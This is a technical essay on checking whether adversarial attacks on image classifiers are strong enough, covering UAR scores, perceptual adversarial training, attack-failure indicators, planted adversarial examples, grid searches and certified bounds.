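The errors from a weak attack generally don't cancel when UAR divides the model's accuracy by the reference's. Suppose that at a single budget the model's true accuracy is 20% and the reference's is 50%, so the correct UAR is 40. If the attack overestimates the model's accuracy by 20 points and the reference's by 10, UAR rises to 100 × 40/60, or 67. Even overestimating both by 10 points would raise it to 50. The errors cancel only if they are in the same proportion as the true accuracies, so a 20-point error on this model would need a 50-point error on the reference.

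UAR can also come out too low. If the search is perfect on the model but leaves a 10-point gap on the reference, UAR is 33. So UAR, unlike plain measured accuracy, is not an upper bound on the true value. The gap on the reference can be large, because a model trained against a weak search can learn to resist only that search, as the Wasserstein models did.

For a single attack, every model's UAR has the same denominator, so dividing by it neither causes nor corrects a reversal in the ranking. But the benchmark's overall score is the mean of six UARs, and the denominators determine how much each attack counts in that mean. For Fog, the six reference accuracies add up to 449.6, so a model whose own accuracies add up to 225 has a UAR of 50. The reference accuracies at Fog's three largest budgets are suspiciously high (68.4%, 67.9% and 64.7%). If the true values were as low as JPEG's at its three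 largest budgets (72.8%, 34.8% and 1.1%), the same model's UAR would be 63. Fog would then count for about a quarter more in every model's mean, which could reverse the order of two models with close scores even if their own accuracies were measured exactly.

A weak search also affects the choice of budgets. Kang and colleagues set an attack's maximum budget at the point where a model trained against it fell below 25% accuracy, or where the images began to confuse people. An attack with a weak search needs a larger budget to push accuracy below 25%, so the benchmark tests a larger perturbation set.

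One of the benchmark's rankings, L2 training above L∞ training, looks fairly safe. In the 2019 version, the best L2-trained model had a mean UAR of 50.7 and the best L∞-trained model had 42.3. The L2-trained model had lower clean accuracy (76.8% versus 83.9%), so a bias toward clean accuracy can't explain its lead. The 2023 version, which uses a different set of attacks and different step sizes, also puts L2 training ahead, by 13.9 to 10.0.

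### Perceptual adversarial training

Some defenses aim specifically at attacks that the developers have not seen. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed perceptual adversarial training (PAT). It trains on alterations limited by LPIPS, the neural measure of how different two pictures look. LPIPS passes both pictures through a network and takes the distance between their normalized activations φ:

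d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

LPIPS distances are similar for warps, color shifts and pixel changes that people find about equally noticeable, so training on this one set should help against all of them. The network that measures the distance can be either a separate AlexNet or the classifier itself ("self-bounded" PAT).

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT with AutoAttack for L∞ and L2 changes, and with 200 steps for warps (StAdv), recoloring and JPEG. They mention no restarts. They also ran two searches over the LPIPS set, with 40 steps each. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) takes steps of a fixed LPIPS length and projects back into the set, approximating both operations. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) lets the search leave the set but subtracts a penalty for doing so:

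margin loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

It raises λ tenfold after each of up to five rounds that end outside the set, and projects once at the end.

These two attacks search the same set, so they allow a direct test of rankings. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. Manifold regularization is an older defense without adversarial training. The lower six rows come from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), which added a penalty called variation regularization (VR) to PAT.

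| Training | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|
| PAT, self-bounded | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Manifold regularization | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet, training budget 0.5 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| The same with weak VR | 21.9 | 2.2 |
| The same with stronger VR | 48.7 | 29.7 |
| PAT, AlexNet, training budget 1 | 26.6 | 9.8 |
| The same with weak VR | 56.7 | 18.5 |
| The same with stronger VR | 56.9 | 30.8 |

Self-bounded PAT scores 4.4 points higher than manifold regularization under PPGD, but lower under LPA. PAT's true accuracy is at most 2.1%, so its PPGD score is at least 11.0 points too high, which is more than its lead. LPA is the stronger attack on most models, but PPGD is slightly stronger against manifold regularization, so an evaluator who wants the best available bound for each model has to run both.

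A weak search can also hide a difference. At a training budget of 1, the two strengths of VR differ by 0.2 points under PPGD and 12.3 points under LPA. At a budget of 0.5, weak VR leads plain PAT by 5.7 points under PPGD but does not lead under LPA.

Small details of the search can matter a lot. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one PAT model with two versions of PPGD that differed only in the projection. The version that moved back along the straight line to the original picture left 45.2% accuracy, while the version that used Newton's method to look for a nearby allowed picture left 28.7%. LPA with Newton's method left 2.4%.

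### Variation regularization

Dai and colleagues define the variation of a network h over a perturbation set N as the largest distance between its outputs for any two members of the set, averaged over the data:

V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Dai and colleagues prove that moving from the training attack to a broader test attack can raise the worst-case loss by at most a constant times the variation over the broader set. That variation can't be measured during training because the test attack is unknown, so their method penalizes the variation over the training attack's set instead. This variation is a maximum over pairs of pictures. PGD estimates it by searching for both pictures at once, and a weak search makes the penalty too small. The theorem uses the true variation rather than PGD's estimate, and Dai and colleagues concede that their bounds can be loose,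 so a strong attack is still needed.

In their tests, a picture counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under both the training attack and the new one. The largest gain was for a CIFAR-10 model trained on L2 changes, where adding VR raised accuracy against StAdv from 0.76% to 34.40%. A stronger attack could lower the first figure by at most 0.76 percentage points, so nearly all the doubt concerns the second. The model with VR is 85.21% accurate on unaltered pictures, so if the attack missed about 40% of its vulnerable pictures, the true gain would be close to zero.

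The ranking is worth checking here because Dai and colleagues apply their penalty, VR, to the logits. This makes it similar to logit pairing, a defense that made gradient search harder without providing much robustness. For Lp changes, the AutoAttack results are somewhat reassuring. At an L2 budget of 1, twice the training budget, accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.74% with VR and 34.72% without. That 6-point gain is much better supported than the 34-point gain against warps, for which the main text doesn't report the number of attack steps or restarts.

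Kaufmann and colleagues later tested both defenses on ImageNet-100 with the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA. UA2 was 25.0 for L2 adversarial training, 26.2 for PAT and 29.5 for PAT with VR. They give 22.6 in the text for the best Lp-trained model, which would make PAT's lead 3.6 points instead of 1.2. Most of these attacks are new, but they use fixed step sizes and a single start, so the test increases the variety of attacks more than the strength of the search.

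PAT's 1.2-point lead over L2 training is unreliable. Weak attacks would favor the model with higher clean accuracy, which is 75.0% for PAT and 71.6% for L2 training. If the attacks missed 35% of the vulnerable pictures on both models, the two would have the same true accuracy. The 3.3-point lead of PAT with VR over plain PAT is more reliable, because PAT with VR has a lower clean accuracy, 69.4%, and the same bias would work against it. The attacks could still account for this lead if they overstated the accuracy of PAT with VR by an unusually large amount.

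### Attackers who also search imperfectly

Real attackers also have limited time and imperfect tools. One could argue that accuracy under a realistic attack is more useful than accuracy under a perfect search that nobody can run, and that a defense deserves credit for making attacks harder to carry out. Accuracy under a realistic attack is a reasonable measure for an ad blocker or a spam filter.

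But such a score holds only for a stated search budget, such as 200 gradient steps from one start, and it should come from the best search known within that budget. The gradient search's rotation scores don't, because ten random tries fool the classifier on more pictures with a twentieth as many runs. Those scores reflect a poor choice of method, and an attacker with less computing power could do better.

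Uesato and colleagues define obscurity with respect to a particular adversary, so a model can be obscure to one search method but easy for another to attack. SPSA, which estimates slopes from random pairs of nearby pictures, lowered PixelDefend's score from 75% to about 10%. The adversarially trained network scored 51% under SPSA, slightly more than its 47% under ordinary PGD, and only 0.2% of pictures withstood PGD but not SPSA. Changing only the search method reversed the ranking, putting the adversarially trained network ahead of PixelDefend.

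SPSA needs a lot of computation to attack PixelDefend, and Uesato and colleagues also treat this as a form of obscurity, since a longer search might find more failures. The need for computation does protect against some attackers, but how much depends on their computing power and methods, and both can improve after the model is in use. For example, DINOv2's L∞ score fell to zero when APGD replaced PGD, with no change to the model.

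Attackers can also run far more steps on one picture than evaluators do. An evaluator who runs 200 steps on each of 10,000 test pictures runs two million steps in total. An attacker who has the same computing time and needs only one altered picture can run all two million steps on it, or try many pictures and keep whichever is easiest to alter.

Which of two defenses ranks higher can also depend on how much the attacker searches. The standard and L2-trained ResNet-50s swap ranks somewhere between no optimization and the benchmark's full search. A comparison meant for attackers with limited resources therefore needs to report accuracy under the best known attack at each of several search budgets.

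## Signs in the results that an attack is too weak

An evaluator usually doesn't know a model's true robust accuracy, but some combinations of scores are possible only if the attack's search is imperfect. For example, an attack can do everything at a larger budget that it can do at a smaller one, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. If a model scores 30% at one budget and 38% at a larger one, the second score is at least 8 points too high. Evaluators can look for such contradictions by rerunning the attack with different settings.

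The best-known set of checks is a checklist by Carlini and colleagues. Seven of its checks need only more runs:

- Doubling the number of steps should not fool the model on more pictures.
- Random starting points, ideally ten or more, should not change the result much.
- An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step.
- Gradient attacks should beat random search.
- Attacks that use the model's own gradients should beat attacks built on another model.
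- Accuracy should fall as the budget grows and reach the level of guessing at a huge budget.
- The loss on a single picture should improve at nearly every step.

Carlini and colleagues warn that an evaluation can pass every item on their checklist and still be wrong. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) points to 13 defenses that came out after the checklist and still had inflated scores. Parts of the checklist also assume Lp attacks. The items on random search and huge budgets need the most changes for attacks on latent variables.

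### More steps and more starts

Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting attack success against the number of steps until the curve levels off. They say attacks limited to L∞ changes of 8/255 usually need 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that needed a million. No such rule of thumb exists for warps or snow, so the evaluator has to plot a curve for each attack.

If the step size is fixed, doubling the number of steps also doubles the distance the search can cover. This matters for ImageNet-UA's Snow attack, whose 100 steps cover only 10 units of a budget of 15. It helps to run the attack two more times with double the steps, once at the original step size and once at half of it. If only the first run lowers accuracy, the search was not reaching far enough. If only the second does, the steps were too long. If neither does, the search has converged, but possibly to a poor local maximum.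 The close agreement between 50 and 200 steps in the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA does not rule out that possibility.

To check whether an attack needs more restarts, an evaluator can run every start on every picture, without stopping at the first success, and count the pictures that exactly one start fooled. Dividing this count by the number of starts estimates how many new pictures the next start would fool, which is a better test than waiting for the score to level off. If ten starts on 1,000 pictures include 60 pictures that only one start fooled, an eleventh start should fool about 6 more, lowering accuracy by about 0.6 points. The estimate gives no information about pictures that no start can fool. For attacks with a random layout, such as Snow, the layout has to stay the same across starts, or the restarts will also enlarge the perturbation set.

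### Comparing one attack with another

Average scores can hide signs that an attack is too weak. Suppose a gradient search leaves 40 of 100 pictures correctly classified and random search leaves 60, as expected if the gradient search is the stronger attack. If random search fools the model on 10 of the 40 pictures that the gradient search failed on, at most 30 pictures are robust, and the gradient score was at least 10 points too high. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks picture by picture. This also saves computation, because the second attack only has to run on the pictures that the first failed on.

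A single-step attack follows the initial gradient straight to the edge of the budget. An attack with many steps can correct its course, so it should do at least as well as the single-step attack. Snow might fail this check, because one step of length 15 goes farther than all 100 of its usual steps combined. If the loss rose in a straight line from the center of the allowed set, the single step would raise it 1.5 times as much. On a bumpy loss surface like that of rotations, a long step can also do better by jumping over a dip that stops shorter steps, and the remedy is then to use more starts. Beating a single-step attack is only weak evidence that an attack is strong, since some adversarially trained models have a misleading gradient close to the original picture.

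For random search, Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples on about a hundred pictures. With a held-out attack, the evaluator should draw random latent variables within the budget instead of random pixel noise. What the result means depends on how many latent variables there are:

- With two or three, random search can cover nearly the whole set and may properly win, as it did for rotations. The gradient score is too high, but the gradient itself may be accurate. The evaluator should report the score from random or grid search.
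- With thousands, random search should lose on almost every picture. If it wins on more than a few, something is probably obstructing the gradient.

When an attack has thousands of variables, beating random search is weak evidence that it is well optimized. In the test by Kaufmann and colleagues, UA2 was 74.1 under random search, so a gradient search that stalled at 60 would still have beaten it.

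A transfer attack alters a picture to fool a substitute model, then shows the altered picture to the model under test. It doesn't need the tested model's gradient, so it can succeed where that gradient is useless. Kaufmann and colleagues tried this with all eight core attacks on 1,000 pictures. The table gives UA2.

| Model under test | Random latent variables | Best transfer from a model without adversarial training | Transfer from an L∞-trained Swin | Own gradients |
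|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4 | 42.1 | 37.0 | 13.2 |
| ViT-small | 69.2 | 57.3 | 53.3 | 6.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 74.7 | 67.3 | 65.3 | 12.2 |
| Swin-small, L∞-trained | 58.2 | 50.1 | – | 21.4 |

For all four models and all eight attacks, accuracy was lowest when the attack used the model's own gradients. Some of these searches may still have been weak. Under Gabor noise, the ResNet-50 kept 30.4% accuracy when the attack used its own gradients and at least 37.7% when the attack was transferred from another model. This result passes the check, but the ResNet-50's much lower score in the main benchmark suggests that the search was weak.

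The choice of substitute also affects how strong a transfer attack is. The adversarially trained Swin was the best source for every other model, which supports Carlini and colleagues' advice to try an adversarially trained substitute. They also suggest using a substitute as similar as possible to the tested model, but Wang and colleagues found that a shared architecture isn't enough, because alterations may transfer poorly between a robust and a non-robust model of the same design. A transfer attack that does no better than random latent variables is a weak test. Kaleidoscope pictures from the other three models left the Swin with 10.7% or 10.8% accuracy, while random ones left it with 10.2%.

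Wang and colleagues warn that a large budget can make transfer look better than it is, because a badly damaged picture may fool any model. The reason a picture fools a model matters when testing whether two models share a weakness, but not when checking attack strength, as long as the picture is within the budget and people can still label it.

### Raising the budget

With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attack can turn any picture solid gray, so accuracy must fall to chance. Carlini and colleagues also recommend an attack with no budget limit, which should succeed on every picture because it could turn the picture into one from another class.

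Many held-out attacks can't destroy every picture, even at their limit. A rotation of up to 180° in either direction covers every angle, and a network trained on rotated pictures may still classify them correctly. Pixelation can at most give each block its average color. Snowflakes that can't move hide only what is under them. But the Elastic attack can destroy any picture. If pixels can copy their color from far enough away, they can all copy it from the same spot, which leaves a single flat color. An evaluator has to work out what each transformation does at its limit before deciding what accuracy to expect there.

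Accuracy should never rise with the budget if the larger budget allows everything the smaller one does. Under the Frank-Wolfe attack on Wasserstein distance, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 39.6% as the budget grew. A plateau is a weaker sign. In the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues trained networks against Gabor noise, and the best accuracy was 79.8% at budgets of both 12.5 and 25. It then fell to 14.6% at 1,600, so the plateau did not mean the search had stopped working.

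Testing only small budgets can also mislead. Kang and colleagues found that a network with L2 adversarial training seemed to resist the Elastic attack at small budgets, but tests at larger budgets showed that it did not.

### Fog and JPEG

The same calibration includes a plateau that is harder to explain. For each attack, the table gives the best ImageNet-100 accuracy (in percent) among networks trained against it, at six budgets from smallest to largest.

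| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (budgets 128 to 8,192) | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 |
| JPEG (budgets 0.062 to 2) | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 |

JPEG and Fog are almost equally strong at the first three budgets. From the fourth to the sixth, both budgets quadruple, but accuracy drops sharply under JPEG and by only 3.7 points under Fog. Fog never reached the 25% cutoff for the largest budget, so Kang and colleagues must have stopped raising its budget because the images had begun to confuse people. Fog's plateau has three possible explanations.

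Fog can greatly reduce the accuracy of a network that has not trained on it. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a normalized score of 15.8 under Fog, so its accuracies at the six budgets add up to 15.8% of 449.6, or about 71 points. If its accuracy never rose with the budget, it was at most 18% at the fourth budget and 12% at the sixth. This counts against the simplest form of the explanation that Fog may just have a limited effect, with thick fog fooling networks on few pictures that thinner fog doesn't.

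Fog is smooth and has a recognizable structure, so training may have taught the network to correct for it. In that case, 64.7% could be close to the true robust accuracy.

The search may also be weak. The networks trained against attacks of only 10 steps, so they may have learned to resist that search without becoming robust to fog. The test attack aimed at only one random wrong class. Its step size for Fog, unlike JPEG's, did not grow with the budget. If the budget controls how strongly the latent variables affect the picture, each step changes the picture four times as much at a budget of 8,192 as at 2,048, and the search may overshoot.

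One run could separate the last two explanations. The evaluator takes fogs that fool the ordinary ResNet-50 at 8,192, applies them to pictures that the fog-trained network still classified correctly under the original attack, and starts a new search from them. The new search should count any wrong class as a success and try several step sizes. If accuracy falls far below 64.7%, the original search was weak, and the drop is a lower bound on its optimization gap. If accuracy barely moves, it is more likely that the training worked, though a better attack could still lower accuracy.

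Transferred fog is a promising attack to try first. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) optimized fog against some classifiers of satellite and aerial images and tested it on five others. The attack succeeded 83.74% of the time on average, and more than 74% of the time on each of the five. Those results don't show how well fog transfers to a network trained on fog.

### Indicators of attack failure

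Looking at a loss curve for every picture is impractical, so Pintor and colleagues built six automatic tests, each with a matching repair:

1. *Unavailable gradients:* the gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error. The repair is a surrogate gradient.
2. *Unstable predictions:* the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the picture. The repair is to average over many random draws.
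3. *Silent success:* the attack found a picture that fools the model, but returned a later one that doesn't. The repair is to keep the best picture found.
4. *Incomplete optimization:* the last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss. The repair is more steps or longer ones.
5. *Transfer failure:* the picture fools the attacker's stand-in for the defense but not the defense itself. The repair is a stand-in and a loss that cover the whole defense.
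6. *Unconstrained failure:* the attack fails even without a budget. The repair is a different loss.

The evaluator runs the first two tests on a few images before the attack and the next three after it. The sixth is for attacks that still fail when the other five tests detect no problem.

Silent success is a simple programming fault in which an attack finds a successful alteration but discards it. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four widely used libraries. The basic PGD loop also has this fault if it tests only the final picture. Against one defense with a reported accuracy of 67%, the attack discarded successful alterations for 23% of the pictures. Keeping them would have lowered the score to 44% without any extra search.

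Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to seven defenses, using 100 images for each. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its second column lists the main indicators that the original attack triggered.

| Defense | Indicators | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation, which saturates the network's output | 1, 6 | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
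| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only each layer's strongest signals | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| An ensemble of deliberately different networks | 4, 6 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A detector that checks how easily the label changes nearby | 4, 6 | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression plus a layer that misdirects gradients | 1, 5 | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
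| An extra class for suspicious pictures | 4, 6 | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

APGD's automatic step sizes did not make up for an unsuitable loss. It failed on defensive distillation with cross-entropy and on the detector with DLR. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all still set off indicators 4 and 6 on some images, so even 9% may be too high. No indicator fired for an undefended network with 0% accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%, which suggests that the indicators do not always raise false alarms, although two networks are a small sample.

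The sixth indicator is the hardest to interpret. In a second test, it fired for all six robust models, on between two and ten of the ten pictures tried. Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable, but this is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports, because a search with no limit on the perturbation can reach flat regions that it would never reach within 8/255. They report no repaired attack on these models, so the indicator is a good reason to try another loss but doesn't show that the scores are too high.

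Indicators 3, 4 and 5 work for latent-variable attacks as they are. The others need changes:

- The evaluator should compute indicator 1 separately for each kind of latent variable. In a rendered scene, the lamp's brightness may have a good gradient while the object's position has none, and the overall gradient is then not zero.
- For indicator 2, the random points should lie in latent space, at a distance suited to the attack's step size. A radius of 0.001 is tiny compared with Snow's steps of 0.1.
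- Indicator 6 only makes sense for transformations that can destroy the picture or change its class.

Pintor and colleagues made a similar change to indicator 2 for an attack on a Windows malware detector. They drew the random points in the network's internal representation of a file's bytes, because the bytes themselves have no natural distances. Indicator 1 fired, and so did indicator 3, for 12% of the files. The tests can therefore find faults in attacks other than Lp attacks, but Pintor and colleagues did not try them on warps or artificial weather.

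### What recent papers check

Many evaluators now use AutoAttack in place of the checklist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites Carlini and colleagues' advice and responds by running AutoAttack on 1,024 images. AutoAttack covers several of the checklist's items, and RobustBench flags a model if AutoAttack's gradient-free attack lowers accuracy more than its gradient attacks do. Both tools search over pixel changes, so neither checks a warp or snow attack.

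Some tests on unseen attacks use only Lp attacks. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks against one Lp norm and tested them on others. One network had 45.81% accuracy under the L∞ attack it trained against and 8.05% under an L1 attack it had not seen. The second score needs little further checking, because a stronger attack could lower it by at most 8.05 points.

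*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports accuracy under Snow, Pixel, JPEG and Elastic attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions, because unverified code and unequal computing budgets can bias results.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran several of the checks on held-out attacks. They varied the seed, budget and amount of optimization, and tried random search and transfer. But they report results as averages over images, and their curves also average over models and attacks. When DINOv2's scores looked suspicious, they ran stronger attacks only for L∞. Theau and Ducoffe went further outside the Lp family in their runway tests, comparing APGD with both random and global search.

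Some of the missing checks would take little computation. For example, an evaluator could test DINOv2 on the warped pictures that fool the largest ConvNeXt-V2 network, which has almost the same score under Elastic. DINOv2's score would drop if it mislabeled the warped version of any picture it had still classified correctly when attacked directly, and this test would not require a new search.

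## Testing an attack against a known answer

When an evaluator reruns an attack with new settings and the score barely changes, every run may still share the same fault. A more reliable check compares the attack's result with an answer found by a different method. If the set of allowed perturbations is small, the evaluator can find that answer by trying all of them.

### Trying every alteration

Some attack types allow only a finite set of changes to an image. Shifting an image by up to 3 whole pixels in each direction produces 7 × 7 = 49 versions, and shifting it by up to 24 pixels produces 49 × 49 = 2,401. An evaluator can run the model on every version to get the true robust accuracy. If an attack on the same set leaves a higher score, the difference is exactly the attack's optimization gap.

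Rotation angles are continuous, so a grid can only sample them. If a model fails only between 6.4° and 7.6°, a grid that tests 6° and 8° misses the failure. A grid with 2° spacing has a 60% chance of including an angle from a randomly placed, 1.2°-wide range of fooling angles. Halving every spacing in the 775-point grid of Engstrom and colleagues would take 9 × 9 × 61 = 4,941 points, more than six times as many.

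A grid can also amount to a proof, if the evaluator knows how fast the model's scores can change. Let m be the margin by which the correct class outscores the best wrong one, K the most that m can change per degree, and h the spacing. No angle is more than h/2 from a tested one, so the model is right at every angle if

smallest m on the grid > K · h/2

With h = 2° and K = 0.3, every tested margin must exceed 0.3. K is hard to set because finding its smallest valid value for a deep network is computationally intractable in general, and too large a value makes the condition impossible to meet.

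Wang and colleagues, who built GeoRobust, also timed grid searches against an ImageNet ResNet-50.

| What varies | Parameters | Grid points per picture | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 2,000 | 4.7 |
| Shifts | 2 | 5,000 | 11.9 |
| Shifts and scaling | 3 | 10,000 | 28.6 |
| Shifts, scaling and rotation | 4 | 100,000 | 251.3 |

At about 250 seconds per picture, a grid search of 10,000 test pictures would take 29 days on one graphics card. Even a grid of 100,000 points tests only about 18 values for each of four parameters. When rotation and shifts were combined, accuracy was 49% under the grid search and 46% under GeoRobust, which took a seventh of the time. The grid's score was therefore at least 3 points too high, and an evaluator who treated it as the true accuracy would have missed the error.

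A grid can still test part of a much larger attack. The evaluator could fix the intensity of all but two snowflakes, try 100 values for each of the two, and let the gradient search adjust the same pair. If the search misses failures that the grid finds, the search is faulty, and the fault is fairly easy to trace with only two variables. Even if the search and the grid agree, the search may still get stuck when adjusting thousands of flakes at once.

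### Planting an adversarial example

When a set of possible alterations is too large to check one by one, an evaluator can change the model so that at least one of them is sure to fool it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test. A standard network has a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which turns those numbers into class scores. The test keeps the extractor and replaces the final layer separately for each test picture.

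1. Draw many randomly altered copies of the picture from inside the budget, usually 999, keeping a small distance from the edge.
2. Draw one more copy at the very edge. For an L∞ budget, this is a copy in which every pixel value changes by the full ε.
3. Run the original picture and all the copies through the feature extractor.
4. Train a new linear layer with two classes. The original and the inner copies belong to the first class, and the edge copy belongs to the second. If no layer separates them perfectly, skip this picture.
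5. Scale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the old model's, because very large or very small scores can themselves defeat an attack. Then move its decision boundary close to the edge copy.
6. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the new model, starting from the unaltered picture.

The edge copy is within the budget and the new model classifies it differently from the original, so it is an adversarial example by construction. A perfect search would therefore succeed on every picture. Zimmermann and colleagues require a success rate of 0.95 to pass the test.

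They applied the test to the evaluations of thirteen published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images for each. Eleven evaluations failed the test. Stronger attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defenses, so all thirteen original scores were inflated, and the test had detected eleven of them.

No one had published a successful attack on one of these defenses, by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack found the planted example on only 4% of pictures because a programming error let part of the network keep updating its internal averages, which changed the model during the search. Zimmermann and colleagues froze those averages and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then succeeded on every planted example, and the defense's real accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

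Defenses that reject suspicious pictures need two versions of the test, because an attack has to fool the classifier without setting off the detector. The detector accepts the planted copy in the first version and rejects it in the second, where the attack has to find a copy that sets off the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack on one such defense scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

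In one of the two evaluations that wrongly passed, the attack pushed each picture away from the class the model predicted. That prediction was sometimes already wrong, so the attack corrected some of the model's mistakes. The test can't catch this flaw because the new model's prediction is always correct before the attack. In the other evaluation, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to distinguish a good attack from a bad one.

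The test's difficulty depends mainly on how close the decision boundary is to the planted copy. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting, making the test easier until the attack passes, and then checking that random guessing does much worse. An evaluator can get almost any attack to pass by making the test easy enough. The random success rate is the main safeguard against this, so a pass reported without it shows very little.

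The new final layer can also hide faults in the attack's loss and choice of target. With only two classes, cross-entropy exceeds ln 2 exactly when the model is wrong, which removes the mismatch between loss and error that Robey and colleagues describe. An attack that targets a randomly chosen wrong class has only one class to pick from, so the test can't reveal a poor choice of target. The DLR loss needs a third class score, so it can't run on the new model without a dummy class. An evaluator still has to check the loss and the choice of target on the original model.

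An attack that fails the test can still give useful results. Four of the stronger attacks also missed the pass mark, yet they broke the defenses. Cutting accuracy to 2% shows that a defense is broken, however the attack performs on planted examples.

### Planting a warp or a compressed picture

All thirteen defenses faced L∞ attacks, but the same construction should work for any transformation A. The evaluator draws latent variables instead of pixel changes:

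inner copies: A(x, δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.95ε
planted copy: A(x, δ\*) with ‖δ\*‖ = ε

The attack then searches over δ as usual. If the attack has a random layout, such as the positions of the snowflakes, the layout must stay the same throughout, or the planted copy may fall outside the set.

For a warp, δ is a field of arrows. It works better to draw random arrows on a coarse 8 × 8 grid, interpolate between them, and scale the whole field to the full budget than to draw each arrow independently. Independent neighboring arrows point in different directions, so smoothing the field cancels most of them and leaves the picture almost unchanged. The inner copies should include fields of the same kind. If they were all rough and the planted field was smooth, the new layer could learn to recognize smoothness, and almost any smooth warp would fool it.

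The inner copies should also include weaker versions of the planted warp, for example at 50% and 95% of its strength. The new layer then has to put them in the first class, so the search must go nearly to the edge of the budget in that direction. The same method could expose the short steps of ImageNet-UA's Snow attack, which can't get from the center to a planted copy at the edge. The attack would pass only if the new layer happened to misclassify something closer.

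Rounding during compression can make different latent variables produce the same picture. Suppose a coefficient starts at 23, the table entry is 10, and the budget allows a change of 4. The planted copy raises the coefficient to 27, which rounds to 30. An inner copy at 95% of the budget raises it to 26.8, which also rounds to 30. If this happens to every coefficient, the two pictures are identical and no layer can separate them. An inner copy has to raise this coefficient by less than 2 to round to 20 instead. The evaluator should therefore compare the coefficients after rounding and keep only inner copies that differ from the planted one in many places.

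The planted picture should come from the real codec, even if the attack computes its gradient with a smooth stand-in. The test then shows whether that gradient leads to a picture known to exist. It could also compare different stand-ins on the same planted pictures. If the wiggles in the Fourier stand-in's slope are as harmful as Reich's results suggest, an attack using it should succeed less often than one using the cubic stand-in.

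Passing such a test for one attack on one model is little evidence about any other combination of attack and model. DINOv2 would need a separate test for each of the eight core attacks, and the Elastic and JPEG attacks are the obvious ones to start with.

### Bounding the score from below with a certificate

A certificate provides an answer without running an attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures with a certificate for the correct label, so

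certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

The optimization gap can't be larger than the distance between the two outer numbers.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader et al., 2019) introduced DeepG, which certifies robustness to rotations, shifts, scaling and shearing. DeepG splits the range of angles into short intervals. Within each interval, it tries some angles and fits two straight lines to each pixel's value, one below and one above. The value could cross a line between the tested angles, so DeepG computes a limit on how far and moves the line outward by that amount. For one pixel of a rotated digit, the first lower line is 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle in radians. The pixel's value may fall below this line by up to 0.08, and the calculation has a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.1 to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

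The lines for all the pixels together enclose every rotated picture, along with many pictures that no rotation can produce. A second program then tries to prove that the network classifies every picture in this region correctly. A failed proof is not evidence that the network can be fooled, because the failure may come from one of the extra pictures or from bounds that became too loose as they passed through the network.

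On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified pictures against rotations of up to 10°. An attack that tried 100 random rotations fooled the network on 10.8% of them, so the measured robustness was 89.2%. The true robustness lies between 87.8% and 89.2%, so the attack overstated it by at most 1.4 points. That is very good for random guessing, though rotation has only one parameter. The percentages fit a sample of 74 pictures, with 65 certified, 8 successfully attacked and one undecided.

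An older proof method certified only 28.4% on the same network. An evaluator using that method would have had an interval of 28.4% to 89.2%. Nearly all of that width came from the proof, but the evaluator could easily have attributed it to a weak attack. In the rotation study by Engstrom and colleagues, the problem was the gradient search. The grid search reduced their standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 2.80%, so even a perfect proof would have given a bound almost 60 points below the gradient search's score.

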